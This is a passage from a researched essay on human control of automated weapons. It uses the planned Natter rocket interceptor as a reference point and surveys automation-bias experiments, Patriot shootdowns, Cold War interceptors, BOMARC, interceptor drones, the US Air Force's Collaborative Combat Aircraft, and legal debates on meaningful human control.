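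The same paper also reports the opposite failure, with cadets rejecting correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds, but that figure is probably much too high. It covers 516 rounds, about as many as all the easier rounds in which cadets had an AI adviser (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524), so it seems to include cadets who kept their answer because they and the AI had both been right from the start. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

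Even specialists with years of practice can make serious mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

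| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With good suggestions, the three groups did about equally well. Experience made a visible difference only when the machine was wrong, and even then the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right.

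The experiments by Holbrook, Horowitz and Kahn, and Dratsch all used simulated advisers, so the results show how people respond to something they believe is an AI. Improvements in AI have not made these results out of date. Following a better machine's advice would be more sensible on average, but its rare mistakes could be harder to catch.

### Boredom, surprise and hurry

A person can also miss a mistake because he has been watching for too long. The general in charge of the army's air defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very poor at monitoring a machine that nearly always works. Because they are not doing the task themselves, they lose track of the situation, and they are slow to notice something unusual and take over. Over months, they also lose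 the skill to do the job by hand.

Tiredness can make this worse without the person noticing. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a 2025 study of people looking for undersea threats, found that automatic cues did not improve detection even when participants were alert. When they were tired, they became more confident in their false alarms.

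Time pressure works differently, because a person in a hurry may suspect that something is wrong but have no time to find out, and the machine's answer is already there. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people switched their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds combined less time with more heavily hidden aircraft, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect came from time pressure. The Tornado case, in which the crew had a minute, suggests that training determines what people do with the time they have.

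### When people overrule the machine

The study with the most realistic equipment gives little support to the fear that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to rely on a machine, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. A Carnegie Endowment for International Peace article (2026), which appears to describe the same research, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, but that more detailed information removed the difference. The article also reports no evidence of automation bias,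 but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically defer to a computer, but weaker evidence that they would catch its mistakes. A person who approves fewer of a machine's targets may be rejecting the wrong ones, or may just be rejecting more of everything, like the officer who stops 30% at random. Participants in an experiment also do not face the pressure of a war or of a commander waiting for more targets.

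*Black Box Warfare* and Holbrook's experiments examined different questions, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Holbrook's participants had only a hazy memory of a picture to go on, and averaged only about 55% confidence in their first answers. The Israeli personnel were judging whether to approve a strike, and could weigh the expected harm for themselves. People may rely on a machine when they cannot see the answer and distrust it when the question is moral. *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military ethical decisions, fits this explanation. Participants often questioned whether a robot adviser understood morality at all, and none described following it blindly, though people might not admit to that.

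People can also cause deaths by overruling the machine. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. Ding includes this shootdown too among the accidents he connects with flawed software development, so the crew may not bear all the blame.

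After the F-18 incident, the US Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This made another such mistake much less likely. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so in Hawley's view the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction did no harm, but in a large missile attack it could have led to many deaths.

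### What makes a final say effective

A person who knows only what the machine has reported cannot check whether it is right. The IFF query sent by the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was meant to be an independent test, but neither an enemy missile nor a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would reply to one. A link to headquarters would have shown the crew more of the air traffic, which the British inquiry thought would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

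People also seem to do better if they decide before they see the machine's answer. The title of a 2026 experiment with trainee teachers gives its result: *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a 2026 study of face matching, found that performance dropped steeply when the AI was wrong, and cites preliminary evidence that deciding first helps. But Holbrook's participants also answered first, and most still deferred to the machine. Those who kept their first answer had been 66% confident in it, compared with 49% for those who deferred. Deciding first probably helps only people who have something to base a decision on.

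Training has to include the machine's mistakes. Hawley recommends that crews practice on "tough cases" and build trust in the system gradually, so that they learn when to rely on it. After 2003 the army added incidents like the two shootdowns to Patriot training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley still saw similar errors in later tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

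More time helps if a person can learn something by waiting, as the Tornado crew could have, but it helps much less if they will only repeat the same drill.

The person must also be able to refuse without being punished for it. None of these experiments tested this, so the evidence is indirect. Patriot crews worked in a culture that rewarded quick firing, and those who held back would have gone against their training and risked their lives if the missile was real. An officer who has to explain every refusal but no approvals will probably refuse less often, even if she notices just as many mistakes.

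### What could apply to a Natter pilot

The Natter's pilot would have looked at the target itself, whereas the Patriot crew saw a symbol that could represent either a Tornado jet or a missile. Nothing on board the Natter would have identified the aircraft ahead for him, so the findings about accepting a machine's recommendation do not apply to him directly.

The pilot would, however, have had a kind of human recommendation, because the ground crew would not have launched him unless they thought bombers were coming. When Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as well tested, participants switched more often for a human analyst than for an AI, and the Israeli personnel also trusted human sources more. The pilot might therefore have believed the ground crew more readily than he would have believed a computer. The comparison is loose, since those participants received explicit advice about a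 particular target and he would only have known that somebody had decided to launch.

Pilots would not have had time to get bored, as a Patriot crew can, during a climb of less than a minute, though they might have spent days waiting on alert beforehand. Hawley's warning about sudden takeovers is more relevant, because the pilot would have had to go from riding as a passenger to attacking within seconds.

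Horowitz and Kahn's task resembles the pilot's in some ways, since both involve telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones in a few seconds. In practice rounds with no time limit, their participants averaged only 2.65 right out of five. But they had to compare small details of wings and tails, and a formation of four-engined bombers is much easier to recognise. Their scores are a better guide to how a pilot would do in the rare difficult case, such as a German aircraft half hidden by cloud.

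The findings on training apply most strongly to the Natter. The crew that shot down the Tornado had completed their training and had a minute to think, yet they failed because nobody had taught them to recognize a false alarm. The Natter's pilots would have had much less training and only a few seconds. They also could not have waited, which would probably have saved the Tornado.

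## Other ways of dividing flying and firing between person and machine

Under the plan for the Natter, a machine would control the climb and a person would aim and fire. Other designers have divided these jobs differently, and German engineers reversed the order before the war ended.

### The Jagdfaust

The Me 163, the Luftwaffe's rocket fighter, overtook bombers so quickly that its pilots had trouble firing enough cannon shells to destroy one in a single pass. The experimental SG 500 Jagdfaust ("hunting fist") was designed to solve this problem. Each wing held four upright tubes, each loaded with a 5 cm shell. The pilot armed the weapon and flew underneath a bomber, and a light-sensitive cell fired the shells when it detected a dark shape against the bright sky. Each shot threw its tube downwards to cancel the recoil.

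A person could hardly have timed the shot. If an Me 163 flying at 900 km/h (250 metres per second) passed under a British Lancaster bomber flying in the same direction at 80 metres per second, the 21-metre-long bomber would be overhead for about 0.12 seconds. People usually need about 0.2 seconds to react to something they see. A pilot could have tried to press a button in advance, but an error of a tenth of a second would have moved the shot by 17 metres, most of the length of the bomber.

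The pilot steered and picked the target by choosing which bomber to fly under, while the photocell fired the weapon. The weapon would not fire unless he armed it. Once he had armed it and was on course to pass under a bomber, it would fire unless he turned away. Arming the weapon was therefore a firing act, and it left him with only a veto.

The photocell could not distinguish a Lancaster from a German aircraft. The artillery shell that strikes the first hot engine it detects has a similar limitation, but it searches a whole area, whereas the Jagdfaust could hit only what was directly above it. The pilot had to fly beneath a target deliberately, so he gave up control over the moment of firing but kept nearly all of his choice of target. He also had better reasons to hold back than a Natter pilot would have had, because an Me 163 could glide home and fly again.

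Only about two aircraft carried the Jagdfaust, and it is credited with one victory, a Lancaster that Fritz Kelb shot down on 10 April 1945. The trigger could therefore work in combat, but one victory is too few to show how often it would.

German engineers were working on automatic release more widely. Fisher, a British squadron leader, questioned German specialists in July and August 1945. His report on aircraft sights covered the Jagdfaust, a rocket-firing procedure called Oberon that never went into production, and an automatic radar rangefinder called Elfe. He also recorded that the engineers and operational pilots looked down on each other, and that the engineers constantly struggled to persuade the pilots to accept the more complicated sights and radar aids.

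By 1945, firing was probably the easiest part of the Natter pilot's job to automate. A photocell could set off a weapon once the aircraft was in the right place, but Bachem had no instrument that could steer it there. Even with upward-firing tubes, the Natter would still have needed someone to steer it under a bomber.

### American interceptors that fired their own rockets

The US Air Force automated the firing of rockets on a large scale in the 1950s. *The Rocket-Bearing Interceptors*, a chapter of an official history of its Air Defense Command, explains why the Air Force gave up guns. A pilot with fixed guns had to keep the nose slightly ahead of the bomber and turn with it. This curved path brought the fighter in behind the bomber's tail, within range of its guns. To fire a salvo of rockets, the fighter had to be in the right position for only an instant, so the pilot could approach from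 any direction, flying straight towards the point where the rockets and the bomber would meet, on what the Air Force called a lead-collision course.

Nobody could judge such a course well by eye, particularly at night or in cloud, so a radar and a computer did the calculation. The F-86D had one seat and carried 24 rockets, as many as a Natter with a full load of Föhns. Its attack went as follows:

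1. Controllers on the ground directed the pilot towards the bomber, and the pilot searched for it on the aircraft's radar, which could usually detect a large bomber at 15 to 25 miles.
2. At 10 to 15 miles the pilot locked the radar onto the target, and it tracked the target automatically from then on.
3. A dot appeared on the screen. The pilot steered so as to keep it in the middle of a circle.
4. Twenty seconds before the rockets were due to hit, the circles on the screen began to shrink, which showed the time remaining.
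5. With four seconds to go until firing, according to Paulos, in *A Pioneering Aircraft*, the system prompted the pilot to arm the rockets.
6. The computer fired them at the moment it had calculated, and an X appeared on the screen.

In an attack from the side, the pilot steered only up and down for the last four and a half seconds. The computer corrected errors to the left or right, presumably by firing slightly earlier or later, since the bomber was moving across the fighter's path.

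The pilot of an F-86D would have had much more time than a Natter pilot. If the fighter flew at 900 km/h and the bomber at 540 km/h, on courses at right angles, they would close at about 290 metres per second. The pilot would then have between 55 and 85 seconds from lock-on to reaching the bomber, compared with three to seventeen seconds for the Natter's pilot. But in cloud or darkness the F-86D's pilot saw only marks on a radar screen. He could use the extra time to question the attack only if somebody else told him what the mark was.

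### Ground computers and the F-106

SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment) was a network of American air defence centres whose computers tracked aircraft by radar and calculated how to intercept them. SAGE could send its instructions straight to an interceptor through a data link. The F-106, which entered service in 1959, combined this link with an onboard control system called the MA-1. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Convair F-106A Delta Dart*, the MA-1 could take over after take-off, fly the aircraft to its attack position, fire its missiles, break off and return it to the area of its base, where the pilot landed it.

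*History of Air Defense Weapons 1946*, an official study by McMullen, describes the pilot's main function during the flight as monitoring the system. A technician who had worked on the MA-1 remembered the pilot doing more. In *automatic flight control system* (MOW, 2015), a thread on a website about the F-106, he recalled that the pilot worked the throttle, locked the radar onto the target, chose the weapon and pulled the trigger. In most modes, though, the trigger was "only an OK to fire when ready", and the MA-1 released the weapon when its own conditions were met. In manual mode the weapon left when the pilot pulled the trigger. He was writing some 45 years after he last worked on the system, but his account fits the museum's, since a system can fire the missiles and still need the pilot's permission.

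By this account, pulling the trigger was still an act of firing, but it now gave permission for the weapon to fire a little later, as when someone tells a photographer to take the picture once everybody is looking. If the pilot had to keep the trigger pressed, letting go before the weapon left would also have withdrawn that permission.

The pilot lost little by giving up the exact moment of firing, because a second's difference matters a great deal for hitting the bomber but hardly at all for whether anyone should shoot it down. A more serious limit on the pilot's consent was that controllers had chosen the target and a radar had found it. A pilot who consented in cloud was agreeing that the mark on the screen was the aircraft the controllers meant, and that they were right about it. The Natter's pilot would have been able to see the aircraft he was agreeing to attack.

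The delay between consent and firing can also matter, because the facts may change in between. Four seconds leaves little time for that. If a pilot could give permission ten minutes ahead, the same trigger would be much weaker evidence of control.

The MA-1 was also less capable in service than it was designed to be. McMullen reports that its map display was so unreliable that the Air Force disconnected it, and that by February 1960 Air Defense Command had a list of 63 changes it wanted. The F-106 was an all-weather interceptor, but its navigation, communication and landing systems kept failing, so from March 1960 pilots could fly it on instruments only if the clouds were above 5,000 feet and visibility was at least five miles.

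### The runaway drone of 1956

On 16 August 1956 the US Navy lost control of a radio-controlled target drone, an old Hellcat fighter, which turned towards Los Angeles. The Air Force sent two F-89D interceptors to shoot it down. Each had a pilot and a radar observer, and carried 104 unguided rockets and no guns.

USNI Blog's *Flightdeck Friday* recounts that the crews followed the drone and waited for it to reach thinly populated country. Their fire control had one automatic mode for attacks in level flight and another for attacks in a turn. The drone was circling almost constantly, so they chose the mode for turns. They tried several times, but a design fault kept the rockets from firing. When the drone headed back towards Los Angeles, the crews switched to manual firing, but they had no gun sights to aim with. According to The X-Hunters' *f6f 5k accident*, the Air Force had removed the sights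 a month earlier because pilots who fired automatically had no apparent use for them.

The two aircraft fired all 208 of their rockets in three rounds of salvos, and every rocket missed. The rockets started brush fires over about 600 acres, and fragments hit two houses in the town of Palmdale and a car on the road. Nobody was hurt. The drone flew on until it ran out of fuel and crashed in the desert.

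If each rocket had had an independent 5% chance of hitting, as in the earlier illustration for the Natter, the chance of 208 misses would have been about one in 40,000. More likely, the salvos were badly aimed, so the rockets missed together. This also casts doubt on the Natter's armament, because trained crews missed a target that was slow, alone and unarmed. However, McMullen also reports that six Me 262s armed with R4M rockets destroyed 14 American bombers in a combat test shortly before the end of the war. Their pilots had sights. A Natter pilot would also have had a sight, and a formation to shoot at, but far less training.

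The F-89D crews had kept the authority to fire by hand but had lost the equipment to do it properly. The commander of the Air Force's gunnery centre at Yuma had already described the general problem, writing that pilots using the new systems no longer had the several alternatives that the older gun systems gave them if part of the fire control failed.

The crews' judgement did some good, since they delayed firing while the drone was over the city. But once they decided to shoot, they probably did more damage than the drone would have done if left alone. They could not have known that at the time, and if they had not fired and the drone had crashed into a crowded neighbourhood, their decision would have looked reckless.

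### BOMARC: a machine for the last stretch

The Air Force also built an interceptor without a pilot, a winged missile called BOMARC that carried a nuclear warhead in its operational form. People on the ground chose the target, and the missile launched only on their order. SAGE then steered it for most of the flight, and a radar seeker in its nose took over for the last part. This is close to what the Natter would have been if Bachem had had a homing device. After launch, the attack needed no further human action, although the test crews could destroy a missile that went wrong.

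McMullen's account of the tests gives some idea of how hard the Natter's handover would have been. In September 1958 a BOMARC flew towards a supersonic target drone, but SAGE received no information about the target for the last 72 seconds before the missile's seeker was due to take over. The missile arrived too far to one side to correct its course and missed by 12,000 feet (about 3.7 kilometres). This target was much faster than a 1945 bomber, but BOMARC also had better guidance than Bachem's ground crews had. In another test, in August 1958, the same method produced a direct hit on a converted B-17 bomber at a range of 78 miles.

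The seeker also had trouble with its part of the job. In February 1959, one locked onto several things besides its target, and the crew destroyed the missile. Five months later, two missiles rose into their launch position six seconds early because a faulty part in a relay station produced electrical noise that acted as a command. In the 1959 tests from the Florida coast, fewer than half of the missiles that were ready left their launchers, and fewer than a quarter of those found the target. Overall, about one in ten worked. After extensive repairs, five out of six succeeded in one week of May 1960.

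A Natter pilot could not have locked onto several targets at once, and he would have noticed if he was about to attack the wrong kind of object. But with a modern weapon, a person on the ground might do that checking.

### Interceptor drones

Small interceptor drones now make a division of work like BOMARC's cheap enough for everyday use. Ukraine flies them against Shahed-type attack drones, slow propeller-driven aircraft that cost far less than most anti-aircraft missiles. Typically, a radar finds the attacker and a ground crew launches an interceptor towards it. Designs differ in whether a person or the machine handles the final stage of the interception.

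A pilot on the ground steers the Sting, an interceptor from the Ukrainian group Wild Hornets, towards its target by watching its camera picture through video goggles. Merops, an American system that reached Poland and Romania in late 2025 after use in Ukraine, launches a small drone that can be steered by an operator or fly and home in by itself. Anvil, from the American company Anduril, flies itself towards a drone that ground sensors have detected and sends back pictures so that the operator can confirm the target before Anvil rams it.

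When a person steers the interceptor to the end of the attack, as in the basic way of flying a Sting, the work is divided much as it was in the Natter, except that the pilot is not on board. Other people and a radar bring the interceptor to the right area, and the pilot finds the target, aims and completes the attack. If the pilot does nothing, the interceptor will almost certainly miss.

Automatic homing reverses the Natter's order. The operator picks the target and tells the drone to attack it, and the machine flies the last stretch. That command is the act of firing. There is no attack without it, and once it is given, the attack goes ahead by default. The operator can then at most veto the attack, which requires a working radio link. Jamming or a hill can cut the link, and automatic homing is used partly so that the drone can finish the attack when that happens. This makes the weapon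 more reliable, but it also means that an attack can continue after the operator has lost the ability to stop it.

This may still leave the operator with better control than the Natter's pilot had. Suppose an interceptor flying at 300 km/h approaches a Shahed from behind at 185 km/h. The gap closes at 32 metres per second, so the last 500 metres take about 16 seconds. An operator who doesn't have to steer can spend that time looking at the picture. The operator is also in no danger, and an interceptor that hasn't hit anything may be able to try again.

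A mistake also usually does less harm, because a Shahed has nobody on board. The serious errors would be hitting a crewed aircraft or dropping wreckage on people below. An operator who sees a clear picture can probably avoid hitting a crewed aircraft, but needs to know what is underneath to keep wreckage from falling on people.

### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that the US Air Force is buying to fly alongside its crewed fighters. The Air Force awarded production contracts to Anduril and General Atomics in June 2026 and wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. Software flies the jets, and they carry the AIM-120, a radar-guided missile. This puts two machines between the person and the target: an aircraft that flies to a firing position and a missile that homes in.

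In July 2026 the Air Force announced that Anduril's YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120 for the first time. Anduril called the test an "end-to-end, beyond-line-of-sight strike" (D'Urso, *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*, 2026). General Atomics' YFQ-42A fired one from its internal weapons bay in November (DefenseScoop, *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics*, 2026). Both aircraft fired real missiles at digital targets.

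These shots tested whether the aircraft could carry and release a missile and whether the electronics would relay the necessary commands and data. They could not test whether a person would recognise a wrong target, because there was no aircraft in front of the missile to misidentify. The Natter's best test, M22, had a similar limitation.

In early October, an F-22 pilot controlled a single YFQ-44A in flight, giving it "high-level tactical directives" that its software carried out in manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). An F-22 pilot had already directed another uncrewed jet, the MQ-20 Avenger, through patrols and simulated engagements (The Aviationist, 2026, *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test*). None of these accounts describes a pilot in another aircraft approving a real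 missile shot.

The Air Force's July announcement, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, calls human oversight a "foundational principle" and states that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons." Under the policy it describes, the decision to release any weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator", who keeps command and control of the aircraft at all times.

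In the same announcement General Dale White, who manages the Air Force's major weapons programmes, said the tests had confirmed that the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". This can still be consistent with the promise not to use weapons autonomously, if a human decides that a missile should be fired and software then manoeuvres the aircraft, prepares the missile and releases it at a suitable moment. That arrangement would be the same as the F-106's "OK to fire when ready", except that the pilot would be in a different aircraft.

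But "pilot-defined parameters" could mean that a pilot marks one aircraft on a screen and authorises one missile against it, or that a pilot outlines an area 50 kilometres across and authorises the CCA to fire at anything inside it that matches a description of an enemy fighter. In the second case the software would select the targets, and the CCA would be an autonomous weapon system in the ordinary sense, even though a person had set the limits. The announcement's wording about the release of "any" weapon fits the first case much better. The Air Force probably means that, but it has not given enough detail to rule out the second.

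The Air Force has said little publicly about how approval works. It reports that earlier trials checked the data link between the aircraft and its weapon, to ensure that the aircraft carried out an operator's commands precisely in a simulated environment. Its announcement does not explain what the operator sees before approving, whether one approval covers one missile or several, how long an approval lasts, whether the operator can withdraw it, or what the aircraft does if the link fails after approval. The promise that a human keeps control "at all times" would be hard to keep under heavy jamming, unless the aircraft held its fire whenever it lost contact.

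An F-22 has one seat, so a pilot who approved a CCA's shots would have to do so while flying and perhaps fighting. The October test involved one CCA. Requests for approval from several CCAs could arrive together, and a pilot might have no more time for each than a Natter pilot would have had. The Air Force planned to try both CCA models in an exercise called Emerald Flag in December, but a spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the service would release only limited details afterwards.

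### Did the human tasks disappear?

The table compares the arrangements with the plan for the Natter.

| Weapon | Who or what steers at the end | Who picks the target | Who or what fires | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natter (as planned) | Pilot | Pilot, within the formation the ground crew chose | Pilot | Nothing fires |
| Jagdfaust | Pilot | Pilot | Photocell, once armed | Nothing fires if unarmed; if armed and on course under a bomber, it fires |
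| F-86D | Pilot, following a dot | Ground controllers, then pilot by radar lock | Computer, after the pilot arms the rockets | Nothing fires |
| F-106, automatic mode | MA-1, with the pilot on the throttle | Ground controllers, then pilot by radar lock | MA-1, after the pilot pulls the trigger | Nothing fires |
| BOMARC | Its own seeker | People on the ground | The missile itself | No launch; after launch, the attack continues |
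| Interceptor drone with automatic homing | Drone | Operator | Drone, after the operator's command | No attack before the command; afterwards it continues |
| CCA | Software | Not public in detail | The aircraft, after a human decision | By stated policy, nothing fires |

The Natter's pilot was there to do what no available device could, which suggests that people would lose such jobs as soon as a device could do them. Devices did take over several of these jobs. The photocell took over timing the shot, and the seeker in BOMARC replaced the pilot altogether. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force describes the F-86D as having an electronic system in place of the second crew member that other interceptors carried.

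But the Air Force kept a second crew member in some other interceptors. The F-94C and F-89D had fire control much like the F-86D's but carried a radar observer in the back seat, as did the later F-101B, which had a more advanced system. One reason may have been that one person needed a lot of help to do both jobs. In a trial in early 1954, the Air Force found that an average pilot could manage the F-86D alone after enough training, but for the time being needed very close direction from the ground.

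The F-106 is a stronger counterexample. The MA-1 was designed to do almost everything between take-off and landing, and BOMARC showed that an interceptor could work without a pilot. Yet the F-106 remained in service with a pilot until 1988, according to FAS, while the Air Force retired the last BOMARCs in 1972. Unlike a missile, a pilot could look at an unknown aircraft and come home without firing. The pilot could also take over when the MA-1 failed. The designers had automated the interception they expected, but on many air-defence flights nobody wanted to shoot anything down.

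Some of the work moved from aircrews to mechanics. The Yuma commander wrote that the crew's skill had been of prime importance with gun systems, whereas the new systems had to be in correct working order. That made mechanics more important, and there were too few of them. Between mid-1953 and mid-1954, on average no more than half of the F-86Ds were fit to fly. A mechanic who adjusted a radar badly could now cause an error that a pilot might once have made in the air.

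The Air Force is keeping the decision to fire for people, although by White's account the CCA can carry out the firing sequence itself. This is the clearest departure from Bachem's reasoning. Because the person is there to decide rather than to aim, the designers have a reason to provide information that isn't needed to hit the target. They may still fail to provide it, since a CCA can hit an aircraft that its operator has never properly identified, whereas the Natter's pilot would have missed a bomber he couldn't see.

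Designers can also take information away from a person who stays on board. The MA-1's map display originally showed the F-106's pilot only the area still within range. According to the former technician, the Air Force switched this feature off in the mid-1960s because it showed pilots that they would not have enough fuel to get back to land on most interceptions from coastal bases. This is one man's memory, and there may have been other reasons. If he was right, pilots who still controlled the trigger could no longer see information that might have made some of them turn back.

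## Whether control can be exercised before launch, and what current rules require

If the former technician remembered correctly, the Air Force influenced F-106 pilots by switching off part of a map long before any of them would have fired. Some writers on autonomous weapons think people likewise exercise most of their control over a weapon before launch. Designers, testers, planners and commanders decide what it can do, where it may go and whether to use it at all. In these writers' view, the person at the last step gets far too much attention.

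### The case against looking at the last step

The legal scholar Lena Trabucco opens an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, with an imaginary strike. A drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote place, predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and requests permission to attack. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating. With one second left, the drone fires without an answer and kills six noncombatants.

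Trabucco thinks it would be a mistake to ask only whether the operator had meaningful control, because developers built the drone and a campaign planner sent it to that area and authorised it to strike in remote places. Her example supports her even better than she claims, because somebody must also have decided what the drone would do if the operator didn't answer. The designers gave the operator a veto. If they had instead required the operator to act before the drone could fire, the operator's hesitation would have saved six people, though the enemy vehicle would have got away. That design decision mattered more than anything the operator did in those fifteen seconds, but it was still a decision about how the last step would work.

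Designers can also influence the answer an operator gives. Trabucco compares a screen that reports a 95% probability that the target is an enemy with one that stresses the 5% probability that it isn't. Both screens give the same information, but an operator might approve the strike when shown the first and refuse it when shown the second.

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* divides control among developers, commanders and operators, and concludes that operators in some ways have the least. They may be overloaded, bored or too slow, and if the interface hides the machine's uncertainty, their power to intervene may be mostly symbolic. A commander can restrict a weapon to a certain area, period and category of target, which may achieve more than intervening at the last minute. The article still considers operators necessary, because only they can watch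 the weapon at work and stop an attack that is going wrong.

Trabucco also objects to the three requirements that Article 36 set in 2013. She argues that the law of armed conflict already obliges attackers to gather information about a target, and that accountability comes after an attack and so does not affect how the weapon performs. She adds that requiring a positive action by the operator would lose the speed that makes autonomy useful. Her point about information is fair, but the one about accountability is weaker, because people who expect to answer for an attack have a reason to be careful beforehand. The loss of speed is a drawback of control, but it does not show that the operator lacks control. Trabucco accepts that requiring a person to authorise each attack would count as meaningful human control.

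In practice, when many people share control, each may rely on the others to catch mistakes. Suppose a developer, a tester, a planner and an operator each have an even chance of catching a certain mistake. If they check independently, it gets past all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). If the other three assume that the developer has dealt with it, it gets through half the time. Just Security's main recommendation is that states specify who exercises judgement, when and where, rather than give a general assurance of human control. Doing so would help with this problem.

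### Certifying the weapon instead of relying on the operator

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, writes that giving operators too much information, too little time and life-or-death decisions at the last step is "very far from meaningful human control". She would rather people decide in advance which targets to attack and under what conditions, and then require proof that the weapon can carry out that decision.

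One of her two main cases is from 1994, when American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. Someone on an airborne radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but the controller talking to the fighters from the same aircraft did not know. One government investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident. The F-15 pilots had far more training than a Natter pilot would have had.

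Her other case is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three journalists and injured more than 20 people. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The Central Intelligence Agency provided the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and a review failed to catch the error.

Cummings uses the F-15 and embassy cases to separate moving, uncertain targets from fixed, well-mapped ones, which she thinks machines can already handle. But the embassy case also counts against her proposal, because the planners made a fatal mistake even though they had much more time than the F-15 pilots and a target that could not move. The guided bomb then precisely hit the building they had chosen. She acknowledges that such mistakes happen but says accountability for them is at least clear. Clear accountability makes it easier to assign blame,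 but it would not have protected the people in the embassy.

Under her proposal, a senior decision maker would first certify that a target was legitimate, and under what conditions. The developers would then have to show through testing that the weapon could identify such targets, respond to unexpected events and follow the rules of engagement better than people could. In her view, the Tomahawk cruise missile meets this standard against fixed, well-mapped targets. In 2019 she thought computer vision was much too unreliable for moving targets, citing a program that failed to recognise vehicles in unusual positions, such as a bus on its side. Computer vision has improved a great deal since then, so that part of her case is dated, but her standard does not depend on it. She thinks armed forces would be obliged to use a weapon that proved better than people.

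Proving that a weapon rarely misidentifies targets would take a lot of testing. If it makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests, its true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. To show that it misidentifies fewer than one target in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 trials without an error, in conditions similar to those of the war where it would be used. Cummings admits that engineers did not know how to predict a vision system's mistakes in unforeseen conditions.

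### Weapons that nobody watches

If people can decide enough in advance, they may not need to supervise the attack. Trabucco points out that the law of armed conflict does not explicitly require human control. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, among other things, and if an unsupervised weapon can be used in compliance with those rules, the law does not separately require a supervisor. She says such a weapon would endanger few civilians in most of the open sea or in uninhabited deserts and forests. Cummings adds that a ban on all weapons outside real-time human control would also cover fire-and-forget missiles, which armed forces already use and nobody controls after launch.

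This argument is strong when the attackers know the target and its surroundings well and neither is likely to change before impact. A supervisor could then add little except delay and the occasional mistake. The argument is weaker when the flight is long. At about 880 km/h, a Tomahawk takes nearly two hours to fly 1,600 km, and by then a bridge that was empty at launch may have a bus on it. Enemy soldiers may also surrender after launch, and an unsupervised weapon may have no way of detecting this. Cummings's claim that such weapons go wrong only when a person enters the wrong information or picks the wrong target overlooks such changes, as well as mechanical failures.

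Such a weapon can be permissible without being well controlled. A mine drifting in an empty stretch of ocean may harm nobody, but few people would say it is under good control. Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the rule. A government that only wants to prevent harm to civilians could allow an unsupervised weapon in a desert, while one that objects to machines deciding to kill would object to it there as much as in a city.

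### How much the Natter's planners controlled

The Natter had the kind of tight limits a commander would want on an autonomous weapon. The launch order would have fixed the area, the time and the enemy formation. Even at 800 km/h throughout, the aircraft would have travelled only about 18 kilometres in its 80 seconds of powered flight. It could fire only one salvo, and the whole attack would have been over within a couple of minutes. Decisions made before launch would therefore have limited the attack much more than the pilot could, since he could only choose among the bombers in front of him or hold his fire.

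But the people who made those decisions knew very little about what the Natter would do. Nobody had tested an attack, and pressure from Berlin had led to a crewed launch before the autopilot was ready. Even the successful automatic climb Gooden reports would, by itself, rule out only a failure rate above 95% at the usual level of confidence. A ground crew could have chosen the right formation and moment without knowing whether the aircraft would reach the bombers or turn over and fall on a village.

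Control before launch therefore set strong limits on the weapon but gave little assurance that it would work within them. The choice of target would easily meet Cummings's standard, but the weapon itself would not.

Bachem knew the aircraft's faults, but Himmler could still insist on a launch. Just Security recommends that lawyers and technical experts work together from the start of a weapon's design. This would have helped the Natter programme only if one of those lawyers or experts had been able to delay the launch.

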